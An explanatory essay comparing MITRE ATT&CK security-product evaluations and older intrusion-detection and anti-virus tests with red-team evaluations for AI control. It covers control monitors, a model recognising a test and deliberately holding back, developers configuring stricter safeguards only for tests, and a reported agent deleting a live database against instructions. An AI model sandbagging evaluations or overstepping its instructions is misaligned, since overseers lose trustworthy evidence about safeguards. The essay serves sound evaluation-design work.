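# What security product evaluations reveal about designing red-team tests for AI control

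## What security product tests and AI control tests have in common

The ATT&CK Evaluations are public tests of computer security products and services that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has run since 2018. In each round, MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group as they attack a test network, then publish what each vendor's product detected and, in some rounds, what it stopped. The main series, Enterprise, appears roughly once a year. According to Trifiletti in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, the organisation's own account, MITRE started the programme because earlier product tests used such varied methods that their results were hard to compare.

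AI control, a much younger field, covers measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. Researchers test these measures by having a person or an AI model play the harmful system. Test designers have to decide which attacks to stage, how much to tell the people whose safeguards are being tested, what counts as success and how to publish the results. MITRE and the vendors have been working through the same decisions for eight years, mostly in public. How much their experience can help depends on how alike the two kinds of test are.

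### Security products and imitated attacks

An endpoint is a computing device on a network, such as a laptop, phone or server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records activity on endpoints, raises alarms and can block actions. Traditional antivirus software looks mainly for files already known to be malicious. Attackers can check their files against it before using them, and once inside a network they can do much of their work with tools that came with the computer. EDR is meant to catch such attackers by their behaviour. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave federal agencies 120 days to find the gaps in their EDR deployments.

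Organisations have long tested their defences by paying people to attack them. The glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate an attacker. The blue team defends, and a neutral white team may referee. The US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for its classified systems in the 1980s, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

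MITRE gave the two sides a shared vocabulary. From 2010, its researchers studied how to detect intruders already inside a network. They staged "cyber games" on a live part of MITRE's own network, about 250 machines, where a red team attacked and a blue team tried to find it. To describe which attacker behaviours the blue team had caught, they began a catalogue in 2013 called ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge). The first public version, in 2015, listed 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE released version 20 in October 2026.

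The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action and a technique is the type of action, or, as MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts it, the "why" and the "how". A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out a technique. Strom, Battaglia and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics*, described an invented theft of documents that shows how an attack divides into steps. In simplified form, with the tactic in brackets, it runs as follows:

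1. An employee receives an email about a current event and opens the attachment (initial access).
2. The attachment installs a program through which the intruder can send the computer commands (command and control).
3. The intruder sets the program up as a system service with an innocent name, so that it keeps running (persistence).
4. The intruder looks up user accounts and nearby machines (discovery).
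5. The intruder copies stored login details (credential access).
6. With those details, the intruder moves to other computers (lateral movement).
7. The intruder gathers interesting documents in one place (collection).
8. The documents leave the network inside ordinary encrypted web traffic (exfiltration).

Some of these steps look much like a system administrator's ordinary work, which makes detection hard to score. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it during discovery, and support staff run it when fixing a connection. Raising an alarm every time would swamp analysts, so keeping a record they can consult later may be enough. But a product that watches only for ipconfig will miss an intruder who gets the same settings with another command, which is a different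 procedure for the same technique. The paper concludes that nobody should expect to cover every technique, or even every procedure for a single technique.

The MITRE evaluations therefore need more than one number. A sub-step is the smallest attacker action for which MITRE records a result. Visibility is the share of sub-steps for which the product recorded any data, whether or not it raised an alarm. Analytic coverage is the share that the product flagged as malicious. If an attack has 100 sub-steps, and a product records data on 80 of them and flags 60, its visibility is 80%. Its analytic coverage is 60% of all sub-steps but 75% of the visible ones, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. Neither figure measures how often the product flags or blocks a harmless action as malicious, which is called a false positive. The figures also come from two kinds of test. In a detection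 test the attack runs to its end while the testers record alarms, and in a protection test the product may block it.

MITRE chooses attacks by adversary emulation, which means carrying out an attack modelled on the documented behaviour of a real hacking group. It selects a group, writes a scenario from public reports about it and runs the scenario against each product. Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues, in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, treat emulation as a type of red teaming that uses intelligence about a known threat. (The 2018 paper separates the two more sharply. It uses "red teaming" to mean reaching a goal undetected without such intelligence, whereas emulation checks the defence at every stage of the attack.) Emulation narrows what has to be tested, which helps because the catalogue keeps growing and each technique has many procedures, so no test can try everything. MITRE Engenuity,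 the MITRE foundation that then ran the evaluations, argues in its *Methodology Overview* that following one real attacker keeps the test relevant and puts the techniques in a sensible order.

This has a drawback. Pennington and his co-authors warned that real attackers adapt instead of copying their attacks out of a book. If a detection rule looks for a hacking tool by its file name, the attacker renames the file. A good result against a scripted attack is therefore evidence about other attacks only to the extent that they resemble the script.

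### AI control and control evaluations

AI developers increasingly build agents, which are AI models that take actions instead of only answering questions, and use them for their own research and programming. Most safety work on agents aims at alignment, which means training a model so that it does not attempt harmful things. Control addresses the possibility that this training has failed. *AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal of control as ensuring that agents that try to misbehave do not succeed. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, coined the term "AI control" in December 2023. Control measures include monitoring, human approval for important actions, limits on access and the ability to shut a system down.

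A control evaluation tests safeguards by having a red team supply the harmful behaviour, usually through an AI model. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as a game between two teams. The blue team sets up the safeguards, and the red team prepares a model to cause harm in spite of them. If the red team fails, the developer has some evidence that even a hostile model could not do unacceptable damage. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the red team was. CSET points out that current control evaluations rely on human-level red teaming, which makes it hard to tell when the safeguards would fail against a more capable agent.

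AI companies now use control measures themselves. At a conference in April 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the measures in use inside their companies, according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, one of the hosts. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling the agents it uses internally. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, explain that the company treats an untrusted agent as a potential insider threat, like an employee who has access to the office and may turn out to be hostile. The company's list of possible attacks closely follows MITRE's ATT&CK model, with tactics and techniques under headings such as loss of control and sabotage of work.

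DeepMind's measures of success also resemble those in security product tests. The company tracks the fraction of agent activity that its monitors review, the fraction of misaligned behaviour they catch, and the time they take to respond. The first is roughly what MITRE calls visibility and the second roughly what it calls analytic coverage, although DeepMind uses the word "coverage" for the first. The match is loose because MITRE's visibility is a share of attack steps, whereas DeepMind's measure is a share of all agent activity, most of it harmless.

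### How far the comparison goes

The main parts of the two tests correspond like this:

| Part in the test | MITRE evaluation | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is on trial | A security product, usually EDR | The safeguards around an AI system |
| Who supplies it | The vendor | The AI developer |
| The attacker | A hacking group, imitated by MITRE | An AI model playing the attacker |
| Who relies on the result | The buyer | The regulator or the public |

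An AI developer makes both the safeguards and the system they are supposed to restrain, whereas an EDR vendor makes only the defence. The AI developer may also run the test itself. In a MITRE evaluation, MITRE, not the vendor, plays the attacker and judges the result.

The comparison is an argument by analogy. Knowledge of how security product tests go wrong may apply to AI control tests, but only where the same causes are present. A MITRE result for an EDR product is not evidence about an AI safeguard.

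*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should count as a branch of security red teaming, because AI systems consist largely of ordinary software and attackers take whichever way in is easiest. It also reports the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that security testing habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Its reply is persuasive for an outsider attacking an AI product, but less so for AI control, where, as the paper acknowledges, "the software itself is presented as the adversary". The closest precedent it identifies is the insider threat, which is also DeepMind's starting point.

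Even the insider comparison has limits. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), Rohin Shah, who leads AI safety and alignment work at DeepMind, said that the company borrows a lot from security but that "AI is systematically different from humans". Agents may act much faster than a rogue employee and on a larger scale. They may also do harm by persuasion, for instance by presenting research results while hiding their flaws. If most serious harm took that form, an attack might contain no suspicious steps to count, and a method based on sub-steps would be of little use. Lessons about the people involved in a test seem more likely to carry over. A vendor who knows the test plan can prepare for it, and so can an AI developer, whatever kind of attacker the test uses. Those lessons would apply less well if developers had quite different reasons from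 vendors for taking part and for wanting a good result.

Three differences between the settings matter most for test design.

**Testers have a much longer record of hacking groups to imitate than of harmful AI systems.** The 2018 ATT&CK paper says that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover, but the reported ones are enough to fill a catalogue and to write scenarios from. There are few recorded cases of AI systems that set out to do harm. DeepMind's prototype monitor reviewed a million coding tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or from too much eagerness to finish the job. They give no figure for the rest. CSET mentions a real incident in which an agent deleted a software company's live database against explicit instructions, but it was not obviously hostile. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026),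 the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added an "AI-assisted" breach of Mexican government systems. That case helps testers imitate people using AI, but a red team that wants to imitate an AI system with harmful aims of its own still has to invent much of the behaviour.

**A model can choose to hold back in a test, unlike a scripted attack.** When MITRE runs a sub-step and the product records nothing, the product has missed it. MITRE has also released scenarios that others can run. When no attack succeeds in a control evaluation, the result is harder to interpret. The safeguards may have worked, the model may have lacked the skill to get past them, or it may not have really tried. Testers have to take the last explanation seriously because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is in a test. Instructing or training the model to attack helps but does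 not guarantee full effort. This error is dangerous because an attacker that holds back makes the safeguards look better than they are.

**The public cannot replace an AI developer's safeguards the way a buyer can replace a security product.** MITRE publishes its results without a ranking and leaves organisations to choose the tool that suits them. Someone who distrusts an AI developer can stop using its chatbot, but this does not change the safeguards on the agents working inside the company, and those agents could harm people who were never customers. Developers do have their own reasons to want control, since a rogue agent could wreck their research. But CSET notes that the safeguards use computing power and slow down daily work, which is hard to justify in a race with competitors. So the pressure to improve would have to come largely from regulators or public opinion. A buyer can make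 do with a detailed comparison of products that all have gaps, but a regulator has to decide whether one developer's safeguards are good enough for the system to run at all. The regulator cannot decide that from a table of detections unless someone has also said how much failure is acceptable.

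## Product tests and their disputes before attack emulation, 1998 to 2018

In 1997, long before it had the ATT&CK catalogue, MITRE hosted an "Intrusion Detection Fly-Off" to test seven intrusion detection systems, which are programs that look for signs of attack in network traffic or a computer's logs. *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a survey by Mell, Hu and colleagues at NIST and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reports that the testers started with simple attacks and then simulated a determined intruder. Attackers who knew what patterns the products searched for could build attacks that the products missed. Over the next two decades, other testers ran into most of the problems that MITRE's public evaluations would face from 2018, and some of their disputes with vendors ended in court.

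### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

DARPA, the US defence research agency, was paying several groups to develop better intrusion detection systems and wanted to know how well they worked. Lincoln Laboratory compared the systems in 1998 and again in 1999. Recording the traffic of a real military base would have exposed private messages, and removing everything sensitive from a recording proved impractical. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes how the laboratory simulated an Air Force base's network instead. It used a few real machines to imitate thousands, and programs to imitate the staff. Simulated secretaries edited documents, simulated programmers compiled code, and the email included text generated from the word statistics of about 10,000 real messages.

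Into this traffic the laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types, in four categories:

- probes, which search a network for weak points
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a machine
- attacks that give an outsider access to a machine
- attacks that give an ordinary user an administrator's powers.

Six research groups took part. They received seven weeks of recorded traffic with the attacks labelled, to tune their systems, and then two weeks without labels. Each group returned a list of the connections its system flagged as attacks, with a confidence score for each. The laboratory gradually lowered the score needed to count as an alarm, and at each setting plotted the share of attacks detected against the number of false positives per day. The curve shows how many extra false positives come with each gain in detection. Lippmann and colleagues regarded a system with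 hundreds of false positives a day as almost unusable, because analysts would stop trusting it. They did not publish which group had produced which curve, because they wanted to review the state of the art, not compare individual systems.

At ten false positives a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in the training data, depending on the category. When denial-of-service and outsider-access attacks were of new types, the systems caught fewer than 25% of them. Some of what the systems had learned was very narrow, and one looked for a line of text that certain attack programs printed when they succeeded. For comparison, the laboratory had also entered a simple keyword-matching program, which found fewer than 30% of the attempts to gain administrator powers even at 500 false positives a day. After researchers added keywords and adjusted the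 program to the training data, it did about as well on those attacks as the two best research systems. Much of the research systems' advantage in that category therefore seems to have come from training on labelled examples.

Lincoln Laboratory designed the 1999 round to measure how well systems detected attacks they had not been trained on. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that eight groups entered 18 systems, which faced 58 attack types. Only a few of the new types appeared in the training data. The laboratory also disguised some old attacks to get past the kinds of system it had tested in 1998. With no more than ten false positives a day, the best system in each category detected on average 72% of the old, undisguised attacks and 19% of the new ones. All 18 systems completely missed ten of the attack types. The scoring was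 lenient, counting a miss only if the system's developers had said it was designed to detect that attack.

### McHugh's critique and the laboratory's response

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University published *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a long critique of the evaluations, in November 2000. He was most concerned about the harmless background traffic, since all false positives should come from it. The laboratory said that its traffic resembled that of an Air Force base, but it published no evidence that a detection system would raise about as many false positives on its traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of junk, such as malformed packets and sudden floods caused by badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any.

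The imitation base also carried very little traffic. On the four days of training data that McHugh examined, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second. An engineering school with about 1,000 machines handled around 10 megabits per second, nearly 200 times the average on the busiest of those days. Because the laboratory reported false positives per day, McHugh estimated that the same systems might produce ten to a hundred times as many on a busier network.

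He used an example to show why this mattered. If a system makes a million decisions, 20 of which concern real intrusions, it may catch all 20. But if it also raises false alarms in 0.1% of the other cases, which was DARPA's target, it will produce about 1,000 of them, and roughly 98% of its alarms will be wrong. The result also depends on whether a "decision" concerns a single packet, a connection or something larger, and DARPA had never specified what the 0.1% was a percentage of.

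McHugh also found the choice of attacks unrealistic. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts to gain administrator powers and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks, so an overall detection rate for that mixture was unlikely to match performance in the field. The attacks also had few targets, with 45 of those in the test phase hitting one machine and 28 hitting another. A participant who noticed this during training could have set the system to watch only those machines, which would have cut false positives without improving its ability to recognise attacks. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this, but noted that it was easy and within the letter of the rules.

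The laboratory accepted part of this criticism. McHugh and others had raised objections at a meeting in August 1999, and participants then had to explain their systems' misses and false positives. In their paper on the 1999 round, Lippmann and colleagues warned that the low false-positive counts might be due to the thin and steady traffic, and planned to check them on live networks. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, then presented a new test network on which users could set the volume and mix of traffic.

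Mell and colleagues, three of whom worked at Lincoln Laboratory, disagreed with McHugh about the unit for measuring false positives. They thought counting them per day was probably better, because outsiders cannot tell what a commercial product treats as one decision. That is a good practical reason, but it does not address McHugh's point that a daily count means little unless the tester also states the volume of traffic.

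In his critique, McHugh accepted the finding about new attacks as beyond question because it hardly depended on the background traffic or the scoring. For the same reason, he thought the laboratory could probably have reached it with much less effort.

Mell and colleagues compared four ways of providing the harmless activity in a test, each with a serious drawback:

| Harmless activity | Main advantage | Main drawback |
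|---|---|---|
| None | Cheap, and shows whether a product knows an attack | Cannot measure false positives |
| Real | Contains the oddities of a live network | May contain unnoticed attacks, and is hard to repeat or share |
| Real, with private details removed | Can be repeated and shared | May become unrealistic, or still leak secrets |
| Generated by programs | Can be repeated, and contains no unknown attacks | Expensive, and different networks need different traffic |

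None of the commercial product tests in the survey measured a false-positive rate. One, by the magazine *Network Computing*, used live traffic from a Chicago university, but only to see whether the products could keep up with it.

### Anti-virus tests and the Qihoo 360 case

Traditional anti-virus tests are simpler. A laboratory collects malicious files, runs each product over them and reports the share it detects. The laboratory also needs a set of clean files, since a product that flagged everything would otherwise score 100%. For example, *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015), an appendix to a detection test by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, lists the clean files that products wrongly flagged.

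Vendors that know the collection can raise their scores without getting any better at recognising new malware. Anti-virus products rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns that identify malware someone has already analysed. If a laboratory tests with 10,000 files and a vendor already has 9,900 of them, the vendor can write a signature for each and score 99%. That score has some value, because customers also need protection from old malware, but it measures how well the vendor knows the collection. Mell and colleagues similarly pointed out that test results for signature-based intrusion detection systems largely reflect which attacks the tester chose, and that this choice can favour one product over another.

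When a vendor adds signatures for a test, its customers at least get them too. On 30 April 2015, three laboratories accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of improving only the copies it sent for testing (Tom's Guide, *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*). In a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, they said the submitted products had behaved "significantly differently" from those that customers had. The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given the company that year.

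Qihoo's product had four detection engines, and the copies submitted for testing had different default settings from those of ordinary users. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the laboratories' finding that every submitted copy had an engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. Ordinary users had the reverse by default. They could switch on the other engines, but most kept the defaults, according to BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015). The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported the laboratories' statement that the users' settings would give "a considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false positives.

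Qihoo denied sending the laboratories a different version and withdrew from their tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. In a reply quoted on the traders' website MQL5, the company acknowledged that the default settings differed but said it had "explicitly declared" the test configuration when it submitted the product. Even if true, this would not have helped a buyer who saw only the score. The laboratories could not have solved the problem simply by downloading the product themselves, because Qihoo had also posted copies with the test settings on seemingly public parts of its websites.

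Qihoo responded by accusing its Chinese competitors Baidu and Tencent of doing similar things. BetaNews reports that when the laboratories examined those companies' products, they found flags marked with the names of several test laboratories. Such a flag could let a product behave differently when a laboratory runs it, but finding one does not prove that the product did so. Tencent lost its rankings too, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating*.

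### NSS Labs, CrowdStrike and the AMTSO standard

Another dispute was over whether a vendor could stop a tester from publishing. In February 2017, the EDR vendor CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to prevent NSS Labs, a US testing company, from releasing results for CrowdStrike's product in a comparison of endpoint products. CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had obtained the software in breach of its terms and had tested it badly. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published the results. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew its assessment and acknowledged that the test had been incomplete and that it had not configured the product properly.

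The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a voluntary standard for product tests in 2018. Testers who follow it must notify vendors and share a test plan in advance, and must let vendors comment and dispute results. In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under US competition law, alleging that they had conspired to shut out testers who did not follow the standard. NSS Labs dropped the case before trial.

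Advance notice lets vendors check the set-up, which may help them catch the kind of configuration error that NSS Labs eventually admitted, but it also gives them time to prepare for the test. MITRE, which began its public evaluations that year, went further and announced which attacker it would imitate.

### Which of these problems AI control tests share

The Qihoo problem applies almost unchanged to AI control, because an AI developer also decides how to configure the safeguards for a test. It could use a more expensive monitor than usual, or require human approval for actions that its engineers normally let through. It would be tempted to do so because strict safeguards are burdensome in daily use. Detecting the difference would be harder than it was in 2015, when anti-virus laboratories could compare the submitted product with what ordinary users had. A tester cannot download the safeguards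 around a company's internal agents, so they would need to inspect the settings on the live system and check them again after the test.

NSS Labs could publish against CrowdStrike's wishes because it had obtained the product. Someone testing an AI developer's internal safeguards depends on the developer for access, and so would have little leverage in a similar dispute. The two sides should therefore agree in writing before the test who may publish the results, and what happens if they disagree about them.

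Developers have a better source of background activity than Lincoln Laboratory had, because they can use records of their own agents' work. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of the million coding tasks that Google DeepMind's prototype reviewed, staff would have about 1,000 false positives to look through, as in McHugh's example. But real records may contain misbehaviour that nobody has noticed, and companies will hesitate to show them to outsiders. Outside testers who have to use invented tasks should first show that the monitor raises false positives at about the same rate on those tasks as on real work.

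The specific drop from 72% to 19% is less likely to carry over to AI control. Many of the 1999 systems relied on rules written for particular attacks, whereas an AI model that reads an agent's actions may recognise a harmful one without having seen it before. Testers can measure how much better the model does by using Lincoln Laboratory's method of keeping some types of attack secret from the people who build the safeguards and reporting the detection rate for those attacks separately.

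## Choosing which attacker to imitate, from 2018

Lincoln Laboratory's tests in the 1990s contained dozens of unrelated types of attack, whereas each MITRE round follows one to three attackers through a break-in, from first entry to the theft or destruction of data. The results therefore depend heavily on which attackers MITRE picks and how faithfully it imitates them.

### How MITRE builds a round

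MITRE Engenuity divided the work into nine steps, from selecting a threat to publishing the results. The team has 12 to 15 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

MITRE's intelligence analysts start with threats common at the time. They study published reports, malware samples and alerts, and then choose a group. For the 2023 round they chose Turla, a Russia-based group that has infected institutions in more than 50 countries. MITRE (2023) cited Turla's innovative stealth, its relevance to many sectors and the breadth of public reporting about it. MITRE needs public reporting because it cannot imitate a group whose methods nobody has described, but this requirement also biases the evaluations towards groups that investigators have often caught and studied closely.

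Some of the public knowledge comes from the vendors that MITRE tests. MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations' *Wizard Spider* credits Microsoft, SentinelOne and Trellix/McAfee with contributing intelligence about Wizard Spider, a Russian criminal group that MITRE imitated in 2022. SentinelOne's product was tested in that round. The vendor Sophos judged in *Game of clones* (2025) that much of one scenario in the 2025 round came from a report by Trend Micro, which was also a participant. A vendor that has studied a group ought to be better at catching it, so this is not cheating. But a good result may then reflect familiarity with that group more than a general ability to detect intruders.

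Next, the analysts write an attack scenario based on the group's documented behaviour. The other half of the 2022 round imitated Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. In that scenario, developers at an invented company have installed an open-source monitoring program with a security hole. The attacker gets into a Linux server through the hole, installs a backdoor and steals the file of scrambled passwords. The attacker then cracks one of the passwords, enters an employee's Windows computer and records the employee's keystrokes. Finally, the attacker moves to a third machine and releases an imitation of NotPetya, a destructive program that copies itself across the network and encrypts files.

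MITRE's developers then write imitation malware while colleagues build the victim's network. Detection engineers run through the attack to check what traces each action leaves and what a product should be able to detect. In the Sandworm scenario, MITRE's staff logged in to the server and planted the attacker's first tool themselves instead of exploiting the security hole. MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations attributes this to limits of the environment. The round therefore did not test whether a product would have noticed the original break-in.

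Vendors pay for the evaluation and install their products on MITRE's network. They know in advance which attacker to expect. Lex Crumpton, the programme's technical lead, explained in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors receive a document listing the techniques in scope, but aren't told which of them MITRE will use. MITRE's staff then carry out the attack. Afterwards they review the evidence for each sub-step, record how much the product detected, take feedback from the vendor and publish the results.

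MITRE also publishes the attack itself, as an emulation plan. According to MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations' *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview*, a plan contains a summary of what is known about the group, with citations to public reports, an outline of the scenario, and step-by-step instructions in one version for people and another for software. The plan for the 2025 imitation of Scattered Spider, a criminal group, also lists the relevant reports for each step, according to MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations' *Scattered Spider Emulation Plans*. Readers can therefore check MITRE's steps against reports of what the real group did.

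### The rounds so far

MITRE had published seven Enterprise rounds by the end of 2025. The figures for the first four come from *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024), an independent analysis of the results.

| Year | Imitated attackers | Participants | Sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 | 136 |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | 134 |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | 174 |
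| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | 109 |
| 2023 | Turla | 30 | 143 |
| 2024 | LockBit, CL0P and North Korean hackers | 19 | 80 |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | not in MITRE's announcement |

APT3 and Mustang Panda are Chinese espionage groups, and APT29 and Turla are Russian ones. Most of the others are criminals after money. The years for the first four rounds follow Shen and colleagues, and the later ones are years of publication. The 2023 sub-steps come from Sophos, the 2024 figures from MSSP Alert's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals Pit Vendors Against Ransomware, North Korea*, and the 2025 participants from MITRE (2025).

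Sources differ on the number of participants. Some list seven for 2018 because they include only the first cohort of vendors, not the five that joined later. For 2023, AMTSO's *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2023) lists 31 vendors, adding Cisco to the 30 that MITRE named.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that nobody should use the rounds to measure how products change over time, because each test differs greatly from the one before. MITRE changes the attacker every year to cover different kinds of emerging threat, and it tries to make each test harder than the last. The first two rounds used only Windows machines, and MITRE added Linux in 2020, macOS in 2024 and cloud services in 2025. The scoring categories also changed between rounds.

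Shen and colleagues nevertheless looked for trends and concluded that the whole industry had improved at recording attacks. Between the 2020 and 2022 rounds, the average share of visible sub-steps with analytic coverage rose from 69.8% to 85.5%. The visibility of one product, from the South Korean company AhnLab, rose from about 52% to 76% of all sub-steps. Their conclusion may be right, but an easier pair of attacks or a different mix of vendors could have produced the same rise.

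To measure progress properly, MITRE would have to run an old attack against new products, which its published plans make possible. But vendors have had those plans for years, so a good result might only show that they had used them to prepare.

### One technique, many procedures

Comparing results between rounds can be misleading, as one technique shows. Intruders often pack collected files into a compressed or encrypted archive before sending them out. When MITRE did this in the 2020 round, every product recorded it. In 2022, only one of the 30 products recorded it, and none flagged it as malicious.

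Average visibility was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not become worse in general. Shen and colleagues attributed the difference to procedure, because the same technique can involve quite different actions on the computer, and a product needs different abilities to detect them. They concluded that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. The evidence for this technique is thin, because one in 30 is the score that a single sub-step would produce, so the drop from a perfect score to almost nothing may depend on one action.

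The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Archive Collected Data* gives an example of how such a gap can arise. The Center, a part of MITRE that develops methods for defenders, examined a detection rule that raised an alarm when someone used one Windows command to compress files in a folder called "Temp". The rule would have missed an intruder who worked in another folder or used an ordinary program such as WinZip. The Center wrote a broader rule covering several common archiving programs. Because office workers also use those programs, the new rule raises an alarm only after at least five uses within ten minutes.

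Even the new rule depends on a list of familiar programs. MITRE ATT&CK's entry for the technique, *Archive Collected Data* (2020), also includes archiving with third-party libraries and with methods attackers write themselves. A vendor with either rule could truthfully say its product had a detection for the technique, although the two rules would catch different intruders.

The same problem affects techniques other than archiving. Virkud, Inam and colleagues studied the detection rules of endpoint products in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024) and found that covering a technique does not consistently mean covering the same real-world threats. Two products marked as covering the same technique on an ATT&CK chart may therefore protect their buyers against different threats.

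MITRE knows this and deliberately varies the procedures within a round, but one attack can include only so much variety. The 2022 round had 109 sub-steps and 46 techniques, or fewer than two and a half sub-steps per technique on average. A buyer can learn from the results which procedures a product caught, but they are weak evidence that it would catch others.

### What a perfect score can show

Vendors often report near-perfect scores for their own products. Sophos, for instance, reported detecting 141 of the 143 sub-steps in 2023. Suppose that a product misses nothing in 90 sub-steps from two scenarios. How often might it miss something in future?

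If the 90 sub-steps were independent random draws from all attacker actions, a product that misses a share *p* of those actions would catch all 90 with probability (1 − *p*)^90. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3.3%. That is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, because at any higher rate a perfect score would have had less than a one-in-20 chance.

But the sub-steps of one attack are not independent. The same imitation malware carries out many of them on the same few machines, and later actions follow from earlier ones. A product that recognises the malware at the start may connect everything it does afterwards to the same alarm. Failures also cluster. In the 2022 round, eight of the 30 products did not support Linux, so they could not detect any of the attack on the Linux server. Shen and colleagues also found that AhnLab's product hardly monitored the file system in 2020, so it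 missed most of the file collection and theft of login details.

In the extreme case, all the sub-steps in a scenario would succeed or fail together, so the perfect score would amount to two successful trials instead of 90. Solving (1 − *p*)^2 = 5% then gives an upper bound on *p* of about 78%.

The truth lies between the extremes, and even modest dependence matters. Suppose that each scenario has 45 sub-steps and that the correlation between any two results within a scenario is 0.1, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always agree. A standard correction for clustered data divides the 90 sub-steps by 1 + 44 × 0.1, or 5.4, leaving the equivalent of about 17 independent trials. The upper bound is then roughly 16%, five times the figure from treating all 90 sub-steps as independent. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and it could be much higher in a real test.

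None of these figures covers attackers outside the sample. The calculation assumes that the tester drew the trials at random from all the attacks the buyer is worried about, but MITRE picks its groups deliberately, partly because people have written a lot about them. Another hundred sub-steps in the Turla scenario would give a better estimate of how a product handles Turla, but wouldn't show how it handles a group that works differently.

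MITRE has imitated twelve attackers over seven rounds, but vendors changed their products between rounds, so the combined results do not describe any one product. Even if they did, twelve perfect results from independent scenarios would still leave an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate.

### Whether known attackers set only a minimum standard

The usual defence of imitating known groups is that it makes a test realistic, relevant and repeatable. Each of these claims is partly true.

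The best evidence for realism is Sophos's comparison of the 2025 attacks with published reports of the real ones. Sophos took part in the test and so had an interest in its being credible, but it also described mismatches. In the imitation of Mustang Panda, the malware hid inside a legitimate Windows program through the same chain of actions as in a real attack. But the intruder ran only three commands to explore the network, fewer than Sophos would have expected. The intruder also moved straight from the first computer to the server that controls user accounts, without first stealing the login details of a user with more privileges. Sophos called this somewhat atypical, though possible if the first victim was well chosen.

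Timing is harder to imitate. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried to write a rule that linked the archiving of files to their later theft, and gave up partly because its example attacks came from emulation exercises, which run faster than real campaigns. In a real intrusion the two events might happen far apart or in a different order. A product that connects suspicious events only when they occur close together could therefore do better in an evaluation than on a customer's network.

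*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that ATT&CK is detailed enough for defenders to simulate the groups that concern them most. A bank can learn more from an imitation of criminals who rob banks than from a random assortment of techniques. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, argued that such tests were still valuable but that MITRE's had become outdated, too focused on endpoints and "detached from real-world threats". MITRE added cloud services that year, which partly addresses his complaint.

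A less obvious limit on repeatability is that MITRE's automated version of the Wizard Spider attack differs from the original in many ways, which MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations lists. The automated version runs on Caldera, MITRE's own software for imitating attackers. It starts an ordinary program, whereas the original attack began with a booby-trapped Word document. It also looks up information about the computer with standard commands, where the original malware called Windows functions directly. The techniques are the same but the procedures differ, and the archiving example shows how much that can change a result. Anyone checking MITRE's findings would have to follow the manual instructions.

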